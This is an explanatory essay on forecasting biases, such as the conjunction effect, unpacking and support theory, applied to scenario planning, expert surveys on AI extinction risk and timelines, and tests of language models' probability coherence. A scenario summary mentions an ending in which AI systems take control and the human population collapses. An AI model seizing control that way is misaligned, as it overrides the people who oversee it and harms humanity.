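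The theory also predicts that estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to about 100%, while separate estimates for three or more exclusive possibilities will usually add up to more. Random mistakes would produce a similar result. In Costello and Watts's model, the sum of the estimates for several exclusive routes exceeds the estimate for the whole by d, the chance of misreading, for each route after the first. With four routes and a 5% chance of misreading, the excess is 15 percentage points. Random mistakes alone do not explain why a single estimate rises when the question lists the routes.

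*Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies in which experienced lawyers showed both effects. The studies covered injury claims, a custody dispute and antitrust cases. The first three tested how the lawyers' probabilities for different outcomes added up, and the next two tested whether breaking an outcome into its components raised the probability they gave it. The sixth tested whether this affected their advice on a settlement offer. For the same case, lawyers were more likely to recommend rejecting the offer when the ways to win were spelled out, and accepting it when the ways to lose were.

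Unpacking and the conjunction effect are easy to confuse because both involve a longer forecast and a higher estimate. They differ in how the added detail affects which futures fit the forecast.

| Forecast | True probability compared with the simple forecast | Typical effect of such wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion reaches a grid by 2040, through a private company, a government programme or any other route | The same | Estimates rise |
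| Fusion reaches a grid by 2040, and a private company gets there first | The same or lower | Estimates often rise |

Part of the apparent conjunction effect may come from merely mentioning a fitting detail. Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups to rate how likely statements about Linda were, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 4.5 for "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Half of the rise from 3.3 to 4.5 therefore came from adding the "whether or not" phrase, which doesn't rule out any bank tellers.

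### Which estimate is wrong

As in Istanbul, a gap between two groups does not show whose estimate is wrong. Kahneman and Tversky compare such an experiment to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another although no patient took both. The comparison is fair, but the experiment shows only that people answer the two questions inconsistently. There is often no correct answer to check the forecasts against, whereas a drug trial also measures who recovered.

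When two estimates break the conjunction rule, the lower one can be the mistake. Suppose one group is asked how likely it is that 8,051 can be divided evenly by a whole number other than 1 and itself. Without a calculator, many people would be unsure. A second group is asked how likely it is that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, and they can multiply the numbers and be certain. The second claim implies the first, so the answers break the rule, but the second group is right, and knowing the factors gives its members a reason to be equally certain of the first claim.

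A story about the future can likewise point out a route that a forecaster had missed, such as an invasion of Poland. But forecasters can't use arithmetic to check whether the invasion will happen, and its mention in the story is not evidence that it will.

Researchers could ask a third group to list reasons for a diplomatic break before estimating its probability. If this group's estimate was as high as the one for the detailed forecast, the original group had probably not thought of enough reasons. But support theory predicts a higher estimate even if the original was accurate, so the experiment would not show which estimate was better. Researchers could find out by comparing many such estimates with what happened. Neither the invasion nor the suspension took place in 1983, but that barely helps in choosing between two estimates that were both below half a percent.

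For a single forecast, the best check is often a record of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky call using such a record the outside view, and relying on the particular scenario the inside view. Students and professors often underestimate how long a project will take even though they know their earlier projects ran late. The outside view can be wrong too. In a study that Kahneman and Tversky cite, psychology students answered 72% of questions correctly. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, nine points too high, but when they estimated the share they had got right, they said 63%, nine points too low.

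Both estimates can also be wrong in the same direction. In the example with 100 futures, random mistakes raised the average estimate for fusion from 10 to 18 and the average for the combination from 9 to 17.2. Lowering only the detailed estimate would leave most of the error in place.

### Treating every detail as a burden

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises people to feel each added detail as a burden. He says the Istanbul forecasters should have been shocked by the word "and", and should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. Dividing their 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension by four gives about 0.12%, which no longer conflicts with the other group's 0.14% for a suspension alone because it is just below it.

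Both estimates could still be wrong. If 0.47% was a fair estimate for the combination, dividing it by four makes it four times too low, and the estimate for a suspension is still too low. If 0.14% was right for a suspension, and half of all suspensions would follow an invasion, the combination should be 0.07%, and dividing by four doesn't lower the estimate enough. No fixed factor works for every detail. Dividing by four for each of five details would divide an estimate by 1,024, even if the first detail made the other four certain.

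The same problem affects Yudkowsky's suggestion to add up "absurdities", which are probabilities on a logarithmic scale where each bit halves the probability. He takes an experiment in which 68% of people thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. If supporting unwed mothers has an absurdity of 4 bits (a probability of 1 in 16) and cutting aid has 1 bit (1 in 2), the total is 5 bits, or about 3%. That total is correct if the two are independent. But Reagan might have agreed to support unwed mothers in exchange for the cuts. If the cuts were then 90% likely, the probability of both would be 5.6%.

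A preference for short forecasts has limits too. Yudkowsky would have the players in the dice game choose the shorter sequence because it is short. That works there because the longer sequence contains the shorter one, but a longer sequence that doesn't can be more likely. With the same die, four rolls are all green about 20% of the time, while three rolls are all red only about 4% of the time.

The essay also addresses the opposite error of underestimating the chance of a suspension. Yudkowsky says it might have helped the forecasters to think of reasons why the two countries would break off relations, since the question was about a suspension for any reason. A forecaster can do this and still demand evidence for the invasion before giving a high probability to the two events together. Because a list of causes can push an estimate too high, the forecaster should also list reasons for relations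 to continue.

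## How people judge whether fast change is plausible

Scenario planners write stories about possible futures to help organisations make decisions, and many of them decline to say how probable their stories are. They aim instead for plausibility, which is how well a scenario fits what a person already believes about how the world works. The conjunction rule doesn't apply to plausibility. Someone who can't see who would build a fusion plant, or how, may find a forecast of one more plausible once it names a private company and magnets designed by AI. They would be wrong to conclude that the longer forecast is also more probable.

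### Why many planners decline to give probabilities

Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, argue that nobody can assign precise probabilities to scenarios in turbulent and uncertain conditions. They look for scenarios that are "neither too improbable nor too familiar" and that challenge the assumptions behind an organisation's current strategy. The oil company Shell, which helped popularise scenario planning in the 1970s, had another reason for avoiding probabilities. Assigning them seemed to require a complete list of outcomes, and planners looking decades ahead can't list outcomes nobody has imagined.

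Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines, used the method in 2016. About 25 of its managers held a three-day workshop on the company's prospects in 2040, and the company eventually reduced 12 scenarios to three. Anyone who proposed an investment then had to explain how each of the three would affect it. This rule doesn't require probabilities, but deciding how much to spend on protection against one scenario requires at least a rough idea of its likelihood.

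Forecasters can often make a rough estimate when they can't make a precise one. They don't have to imagine every outcome, since "fusion reaches a grid by 2040" and "it does not" cover all of them. Even without giving numbers, a planner can know that a detailed scenario is no more probable than the same scenario with fewer details.

*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) proposes combining the two approaches rather than choosing between them. One obstacle is that planners don't agree on what plausibility means, as *Understanding "plausibility"* (Urueña, 2019) points out. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013) calls a scenario plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence that it could occur. *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (Van der Helm, 2006) notes that people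 in the field often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably.

Planners often make a story plausible by talking it over. In *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, Eidinow and Ramirez describe a storyteller who revises the story after each objection until the listener accepts it. If a revision replaces an unlikely claim with a likelier one, the story becomes more probable. If it only adds an explanation, that explanation also has to be true, so the story can become less probable even as it becomes more convincing.

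### How planners build a set of scenarios

In the most common version of the method, planners start with a question and list the forces that could affect the answer. They link these forces in diagrams of cause and effect, each ending in an outcome such as the number of deaths in an epidemic. For each outcome they choose the two most extreme values that still seem plausible. They then pick the two outcomes that are most uncertain and matter most, combine their extremes in a grid of four boxes, and write a story for each box.

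The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses a looser form of this method. Its main variables are whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced systems. The Centre also considered other factors, so the report has five scenarios rather than four, each with two endings.

In the scenario called Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. A leading company then makes one last, very large attempt to train a better model. In one ending the attempt fails, and people get used to cheap, useful and limited AI. In the other it succeeds, and criminals use openly available copies of similar models for a wave of cyberattacks. In the story, progress levels off by late 2026, but if that date is wrong, a plateau could still come later.

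In Take-off, AI systems automate AI research while American and Chinese companies compete. Suppose a reader gives fast progress a 60% chance, and gives competition between several developers a 50% chance if progress is fast. Together they have a 30% chance. The full story must be far less probable, because it also includes a terrorist attack with an engineered virus at an airport in 2029. In one of its endings, AI systems take control and the human population falls to 220 million by 2196.

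The Centre chose its scenarios to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible, and wants policymakers to test policies against all of them. A policy that helps in every scenario may be worth adopting however likely each scenario is, as long as the set doesn't leave out a likely future in which the policy does harm.

### "Probable", "plausible" and "surprising" futures

Planners hope that asking people for plausible extremes will make them consider more unusual futures than asking for probable futures would. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this in a simulated planning exercise. In 2021 they used a website to recruit 264 native English speakers with university degrees or the equivalent, and gave them brief training in the method.

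The participants studied diagrams of what might drive Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They also saw the latest figures (2,989 deaths a month and a median price of £264,244). They then gave a high and a low value for monthly deaths six months later and for house prices a year later. Depending on their group, they were asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

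Each participant saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex diagram for the other. The simple Covid diagram included immunity, social contact and quarantine rules, and the complex one added a vaccine-resistant variant and foreign travel. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

| Topic and diagram | "Probable" | "Plausible" | "Surprising" |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, simple | £66,413 | £100,123 | £174,251 |
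| House prices, complex | £85,378 | £82,857 | £212,619 |
| Covid deaths, simple | 5,123 | 4,032 | 39,935 |
| Covid deaths, complex | 5,172 | 10,739 | 10,120 |

On both topics, "surprising" produced significantly wider ranges than the other two words. The house price result is stronger. The Covid answers had a standard deviation of more than 124,000, so a few enormous answers probably account for their average of 39,935. With the complex Covid diagram, "plausible" produced a slightly wider range than "surprising".

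The ranges for "probable" and "plausible" were much closer. They did not differ significantly for Covid deaths. For house prices, the "plausible" range was significantly wider, but only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in just the predicted direction. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand the two words similarly, so asking for plausible futures won't broaden their thinking much, and recommend asking for surprising futures instead.

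A questionnaire at the end complicates that conclusion. Participants who had given "plausible" values rated how well various statements described a plausible outcome. Their ratings of statements about likelihood and evidence tended to rise and fall together, while their ratings of statements about coherent causes and a compelling story formed a separate group. They seem to have recognised a difference between plausibility and probability, even if it had little effect on the values they gave.

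The diagram's complexity had no significant effect on the ranges, although participants noticed which diagrams were complex. Derbyshire and colleagues had expected extra causes to add uncertainty and widen the ranges. They suggest that opposing effects may have cancelled out, or that complexity may not matter.

This null result is not evidence against the conjunction effect, because nobody judged how probable a set of events was, but it does bear on the related worry that naming more causes makes an extreme outcome seem likelier. If it did, people asked for "probable" values should have given wider ranges when they saw more causes. The average ranges for Covid deaths were almost identical. The average range for house prices was wider with the complex diagram, but complexity made no significant difference overall. Derbyshire and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects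 of wording, so they could have missed a small effect of complexity. Their participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas real planners may discuss their scenarios for days.

### Past experience and new technology

Derbyshire and colleagues cite research in which participants in scenario planning judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". This makes any forecast of unprecedented change seem less plausible. At the start of 1942 nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, but by the end of the year a team in Chicago had. A lack of precedent justifies some doubt because such firsts are rare in any given year. But every technology lacks a precedent until it exists, so this doubt can't separate the forecasts that will come true from those that won't.

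There is also evidence that people are too optimistic about technology. In *The Technology Effect*, Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) propose that people associate technology with success because they remember the technologies that succeeded and forget those that failed. In one experiment, 63 students repeatedly divided an imaginary $100,000 between a safe deposit and shares in an industry. The stated chances of profit were the same for every industry. On average, the students put 43% of the money into shares when the industry was technological, such as nanotechnology, and 39% when it was not, such as restaurants or insurance. The preference appeared only when a graph showed that the shares had recently done well. When another 84 students divided money among five technological industries and five others, they put 60% of it into the technological ones.

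Another experiment suggested that unfamiliar technology has the strongest effect. Clark and colleagues asked 143 students to decide how much of a metal to take from a shared mine, knowing that if the group asked for too much, nobody would get any. The supply had either a 20% or a 50% chance of being larger than a guaranteed minimum. Some students read that this depended on swarm robotics, which few students knew much about. Others read that it depended on solar technology or on random variation. Students requested an average of 20.1 units with swarm robotics, 16.7 with solar technology and 17.3 with random variation.

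Students in the robot group asked for about 11 units more when the chance of a larger supply was 50% than when it was 20%. The other groups hardly changed their requests. Clark and colleagues see this as optimism about an unfamiliar technology. But asking for more is a reasonable response to better odds, so the other students may have been wrong to ignore the odds.

In a third study, students sorted words on a screen as fast as they could. Most were faster when technology shared a category with success than when it shared one with failure. This was true of 58 of the 60 students who sorted industry names and 49 of the 53 who sorted product names.

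The participants in all three studies were students, and none were asked when a technology would arrive. The studies suggest that people overrate a technology's chance of success, which is different from overrating how fast it will change the world. The two biases may both come from relying on memory. Someone who thinks of past inventions that worked may find a forecast of rapid progress plausible, while someone who thinks of how little daily life changes from year to year may not. A forecaster therefore can't use either bias to decide whether to raise or lower an estimate for advanced AI.

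### Judgments made inside an imagined future

A forecast can depend on two judgments of plausibility: whether an imagined world will come about, and what would happen in it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared" in *(Im)Plausibility2*. For example, if people could read minds, it is plausible that the police would arrest people before they commit crimes. But that is of little use in forecasting unless it is also plausible that people will be able to read minds. Judging what would happen in the imagined world is often easy, and can distract people from how weak their grounds are for expecting that world to come about.

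The difference is like that between a conditional probability and the probability that both events happen. In Take-off, a terrorist attack may follow naturally once anyone can download a superintelligent model, but the forecast of an attack in 2029 also depends on such models existing by then.

Nordmann adds that people in a changed world would have different values and expectations, which nobody today can fully adopt. He advises forecasters either to state how their imagined world differs from the present or to avoid such forecasts. They can ask whether an imagined world would be desirable without saying it will come, or they can discuss where present trends are leading.

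The advice to state assumptions is sound, but limiting forecasts to present trends would exclude sudden changes, which often need the most preparation. Screening by plausibility can also remove unlikely disasters that deserve attention. Nordmann gives the example of a particle accelerator creating a black hole that destroys the Earth. In his view, the huge potential harm doesn't make this any more plausible. A risk analyst would multiply the harm by its probability before dismissing it.

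### Separating the story from its probability

Insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. A US government terrorism insurance programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the date, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar process for catastrophes involving AI. An agency would write a detailed story, such as one about a terrorist who uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability of the events in the story and the losses they would cause. The agency would combine these estimates with figures for real events, publish the result and begin another story. Carpenter and colleagues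 want to keep the writing independent of the estimating. They hope the stories will counter the tendency to assume that nothing worse than past disasters can happen, and that the underwriting will restrain excessive fear.

The argument for the proposal uses a mathematical model. The expected loss from a type of catastrophe is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. If the imagined catastrophes have a combined expected loss of $100 million a year, and an analyst who writes no stories would still anticipate 30% of that loss, the analyst's estimate would be $70 million a year too low.

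This calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. The basic model allows for random errors, which make the total less precise without pushing it up or down, but the conjunction effect would push it up. Carpenter and colleagues consider underwriters who are too anxious about catastrophes bad enough to justify delaying AI, but a calm underwriter could still overestimate how likely a story is because its details fit together well.

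Details help underwriters estimate losses but make it harder for them to judge probability. An insurer needs to know the place and the wind direction to estimate the damage from a bomb in Atlanta, but each of these details makes the exact event less probable. The terrorism programme avoids this difficulty because it asks for losses, not a probability. An agency that asks for both also has to make sure that its scenarios don't overlap, or it will count some losses twice.

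Separating the two jobs prevents writers from rating their own stories, but it doesn't protect the underwriters from the conjunction effect. If they read only the detailed version, they are in the same position as the Istanbul forecasters who read about the invasion of Poland and the diplomatic break together. The agency could check for the effect by asking other underwriters how likely a nerve-agent attack on any city's transport system is in the same period. If their estimate were lower than the one for the New York story, at least one of the two would have to be wrong.

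## Inconsistent probabilities from AI researchers and language models

Readers can check whether a set of forecasts is consistent before the outcome is known. If people give a detailed forecast a higher probability than a broader one that contains it, at least one of the probabilities is wrong whatever happens. AI researchers and language models have both failed this sort of check. The researchers' estimates often appear in arguments about how fast AI will advance, and people increasingly ask language models for forecasts.

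### Extinction from AI and from losing control of it

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times about the future of AI. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions.

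Some AI researchers estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. For example, a government could use an AI system it fully controls to design a virus.

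For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked a larger sample both questions in 2023 and got the same medians. They gave another group a version limited to the next 100 years.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 people, median 5%, average 15.7% | 1,321 people, median 5%, average 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 162 people, median 10%, average 20.5% | 661 people, median 10%, average 19.4% |
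| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 655 people, median 5%, average 14.4% |

In 2022, AI Impacts suggested two explanations for the gap. It might be noise, because different people answered each question, or people might have judged probability by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman think they do in the Linda problem. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) added that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, which matters because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 51 of 100 people say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 said 10% instead, the median would be 10%.

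The differences between the averages are harder to attribute to chance. In 2022 the average for loss of control was 4.8 points higher than for AI in general. If the wording made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The 2023 gap was only 3.2 points, but with so many more respondents, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. The averages also suggest that the effect is modest, since the narrower wording doubled the 2023 median but raised the average by only a fifth.

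One wording may not fully cover the other. A respondent who would blame such a disaster on human incompetence rather than on AI might have left it out when answering about "AI advances". That reading is strained, but if a few people read the question that way, the gap would be wider.

As in Istanbul, the lower number may be the one that needs correcting, so none of this shows that the researchers overrate the danger of losing control. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that a 5% chance of disaster within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance of disaster at any time. By the same reasoning, a 10% chance of disaster through loss of control implies at least a 10% chance of disaster through AI in general. Anyone who quotes 5% as the typical researcher's view should mention that a narrower question in the same survey produced 10%.

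Another pair of answers is hard to reconcile. AI Impacts asked people to assume that machines better than humans at every task will exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. In 2023 the worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received an average of 9%. That category seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, which received 16.2% when people judged it by itself. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, so different samples can't explain the gap. Support theory predicts that people will give each outcome a lower probability when they see the alternatives, as they do when dividing 100%. In 2022, however, the two averages were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%.

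### All tasks or all occupations

Questions about dates produced a bigger discrepancy. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves for each question. The average probability reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

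If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than 2047. But the forecast for occupations is 10% in 2037 and doesn't reach 50% until 2116. If it rose steadily between those years, it would be about 15% in 2047, when the forecast for tasks is 50%.

Earlier surveys found the same pattern. In the 2022 survey, the forecast reached 50% in 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the forecast reached 50% after 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

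Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out several differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war could give a later date for occupations without contradiction. But the forecasts also differ in the years by which they gave a 10% chance, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, and a disruption would have to be both likely and imminent to explain that difference.

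The people asked about occupations had also just estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have reminded them of obstacles that people don't think of when asked about "every task". That would be another example of unpacking, applied to the ways a forecast could fail. Some people may also have estimated when machines will actually replace workers, although the question was about what will be feasible.

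The gap is therefore good evidence that wording affects expert timelines, and weaker evidence that individual researchers hold contradictory beliefs.

The format of the answers had a large effect even when the event was the same. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and asked the other half for the probabilities after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the people who supplied years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. In 2022 the figures were 29 and 46 years. The formats thus differed by 17 years in both surveys. The combined forecast moved by only 13 years between the surveys, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both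 equal weight.

They also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those first shown examples of the odds of rare events gave much lower estimates, and estimates differed by a factor of almost a million between versions of the question.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result concerns policy preferences, so it can't show whether the researchers' probabilities are consistent.

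### How to bet against inconsistent forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives fusion power a 20% chance of reaching a grid by 2040, but gives a 30% chance to the version with the American company and the AI-designed magnets. If a ticket pays $100 when its forecast comes true, the forecaster should be willing to buy or sell a ticket on the simple forecast for $20 and one on the detailed forecast for $30. A trader can then buy the simple ticket from the forecaster and sell the forecaster the detailed one, gaining $10 before either outcome is known.

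| What happens by 2040 | Trader collects | Trader pays out | Trader's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fusion power on a grid | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Fusion power, but not as in the detailed forecast | $100 | $0 | $110 |
| Fusion power exactly as in the detailed forecast | $100 | $100 | $10 |

The forecaster loses at least $10 in every case. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can make one against a forecaster if and only if the forecaster's probabilities break the rules of probability.

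Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to measure the inconsistency of 15 models. They gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next day. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. Then they calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the 14 probabilities.

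In one especially bad case, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock would fall within one range, a 38.33% chance that it would rise within a similar range, and an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. If tickets paying $1 were priced at these probabilities, a trader who bought one on the fall and one on the rise, and sold one on either happening, would make 3.3 cents whatever the stock did, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

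GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model from 2025, was the most consistent. The guaranteed profit from betting against it averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked, compared with almost 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. In the survey of AI researchers, part of the discrepancy could come from different people answering each question, but here each model answered all the questions itself. Random variation doesn't explain much either, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

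Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, though they tested this only on GPT-OSS-120B. One note mentioned having had coffee that morning, and another a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less consistent. The largest increases in inconsistency, up to tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and one giving the writer's gut feeling as "around 70%". This differs from the conjunction effect, because the coffee is not part of the event whose probability the model estimates. It also differs from a mere change in mood, because a forecaster could become more optimistic about a stock and still give 14 probabilities that are consistent with each other.

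Questions about conjunctions increased the inconsistency. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about what two stocks would both do, the guaranteed profit rose by another 0.24 cents per dollar. Asking about all 14 events for a single stock in one session removed nearly all the inconsistency. People also make fewer conjunction errors when they can see how the groups are related, but most users ask a model only the question they care about.

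### Conjunctions, evidence and hidden causes

Some language models rarely break the conjunction rule itself. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models on the rule with 50 items. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 5% of the items and Mistral Large on 10%. Haiku's error rate was 15% in Chinese.

The same models did much worse when they had to respond to evidence. In another 96 items, the evidence for an outcome grew steadily stronger or weaker, and the probabilities should have risen or fallen with it. In English they moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. The worst result was 47%, for Gemini in Japanese. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects the conjunction error more easily because it involves only one comparison. The models' training data probably also includes many explanations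 of the Linda problem.

In their main test, Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models separately for the probability that something would succeed and the probability that it would not. The two numbers added up to 110% on average for GPT-5.4 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fourteen models had totals above 100%, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. The label is questionable, because overestimating the chance of failure would raise the total just as much as overestimating the chance of success. GPT-5.4-mini gave an average of about 57% to success and 56% to failure, which they acknowledge is not really optimism. Such totals are still odd, since support theory predicts that people's estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to about 100%.

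Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on the law of total probability, which says that the chance of an outcome is the sum of its chances by way of each possible condition:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The earlier forecaster gives fusion a 20% chance by 2040, a working prototype a 10% chance by 2032, and fusion an 80% chance if the prototype works. The prototype route contributes 8 percentage points, so the other 12 must come from the 90% of futures with no working prototype by 2032. These forecasts imply a 13.3% chance of fusion in those futures, and asking the forecaster for that probability directly would show whether the answers are consistent.

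Potash's questions worked the same way. In one, several sources disagreed about whether a textile plant would close, and the model had to infer from their past reports how careful each source was. Potash asked seven models for each probability separately. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was equivalent to about 9 points for a probability near 50%. All seven models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of the possible causes added up to 100%.

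The gaps were largest when the outcome was a conjunction of several claims and the evidence was in words instead of numbers. Haiku's and DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers tended to be too high given their answers about the parts, as the conjunction effect would predict, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be too low. So language models don't seem to all share a single bias.

Potash had calculated the correct answers, so he could check the models' accuracy. For every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. This is partly automatic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Breaking a question into parts did not usually help, since the answer calculated from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

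### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A forecaster with inconsistent probabilities can change them to get a better score whatever happens. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster in the betting example changes both fusion estimates, 20% and 30%, to 25%, the total score for the two forecasts falls from 0.13 to 0.125 if there is no fusion power, from 0.73 to 0.625 if there is fusion power but the detailed forecast is wrong, and from 1.13 to 1.125 if the detailed forecast comes true.

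The improvement can be tiny, and it doesn't show whether 25% is a good estimate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No trader could make a Dutch book against this person, who would still lose nearly every bet. In their tests, the more consistent models tended to be slightly more accurate. Average scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100. The scores may be so close partly because the next day's stock returns are so hard to predict that even a very good forecaster would gain little.

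The AI researchers could likewise make their medians consistent by raising the general estimate to 10%, lowering the loss-of-control estimate to 5%, or changing both to 1%. They would need evidence about AI to choose among these.

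## Forecasts made by multiplying the probabilities of steps

A forecaster can guard against the conjunction effect by listing the steps an outcome requires and using the chain rule to multiply their probabilities. Several people have used this method to estimate the chances of advanced AI, or of a catastrophe it might cause, and most of their estimates are low. Critics reply that almost any outcome looks unlikely when split into enough steps.

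### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. At the time, Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had done well in several forecasting tournaments. They wrote the paper for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's definition requires AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

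Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it succeed.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
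| Production of chips and electric power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay the technology past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The forecast includes a step about learning because an AI may have to practise in the real world. Sanders points out that companies still spend billions on sending self-driving cars onto real roads, because simulations are imperfect. If capable AI arrived in 2038, it would have only a few years to learn nearly every job. AI itself could cause a delay if a superintelligent but expensive system warned people to slow down. The steps about war and other disruptions require only that these events don't delay the technology past the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave severe war a 40% chance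 by 2042, but only a 30% chance of causing such a delay.

The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is about 58%, so ten steps at 58% each would give the same 0.4%. The steps would have to average 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. Small changes to every step make a large difference to the product. Adding ten percentage points to each step, capped at 100%, raises the product to 2.3%, nearly six times the original.

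Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own probabilities, and predict that readers will find it difficult to get above 10%. That is probably true of most readers. But reaching 10% requires an average of about 79% per step, so the difficulty is evidence about AI only if that average is too high. Whether it is too high depends on how closely the steps are connected.

The low figure also depends heavily on the deadline and the definition. The same two forecasters gave transformative AI a 41% chance by 2100, and they thought expensive human-level AI was much more likely by 2043 than cheap human-level AI. One critic argued that Open Philanthropy mainly cared about AI that could threaten humanity, which an expensive system without robots might do. Removing the steps about running costs and robots raises the product to about 4%, and also removing the steps about chips and power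 raises it to 9%. The 0.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of dangerous AI by 2043.

### Six premises for a catastrophe

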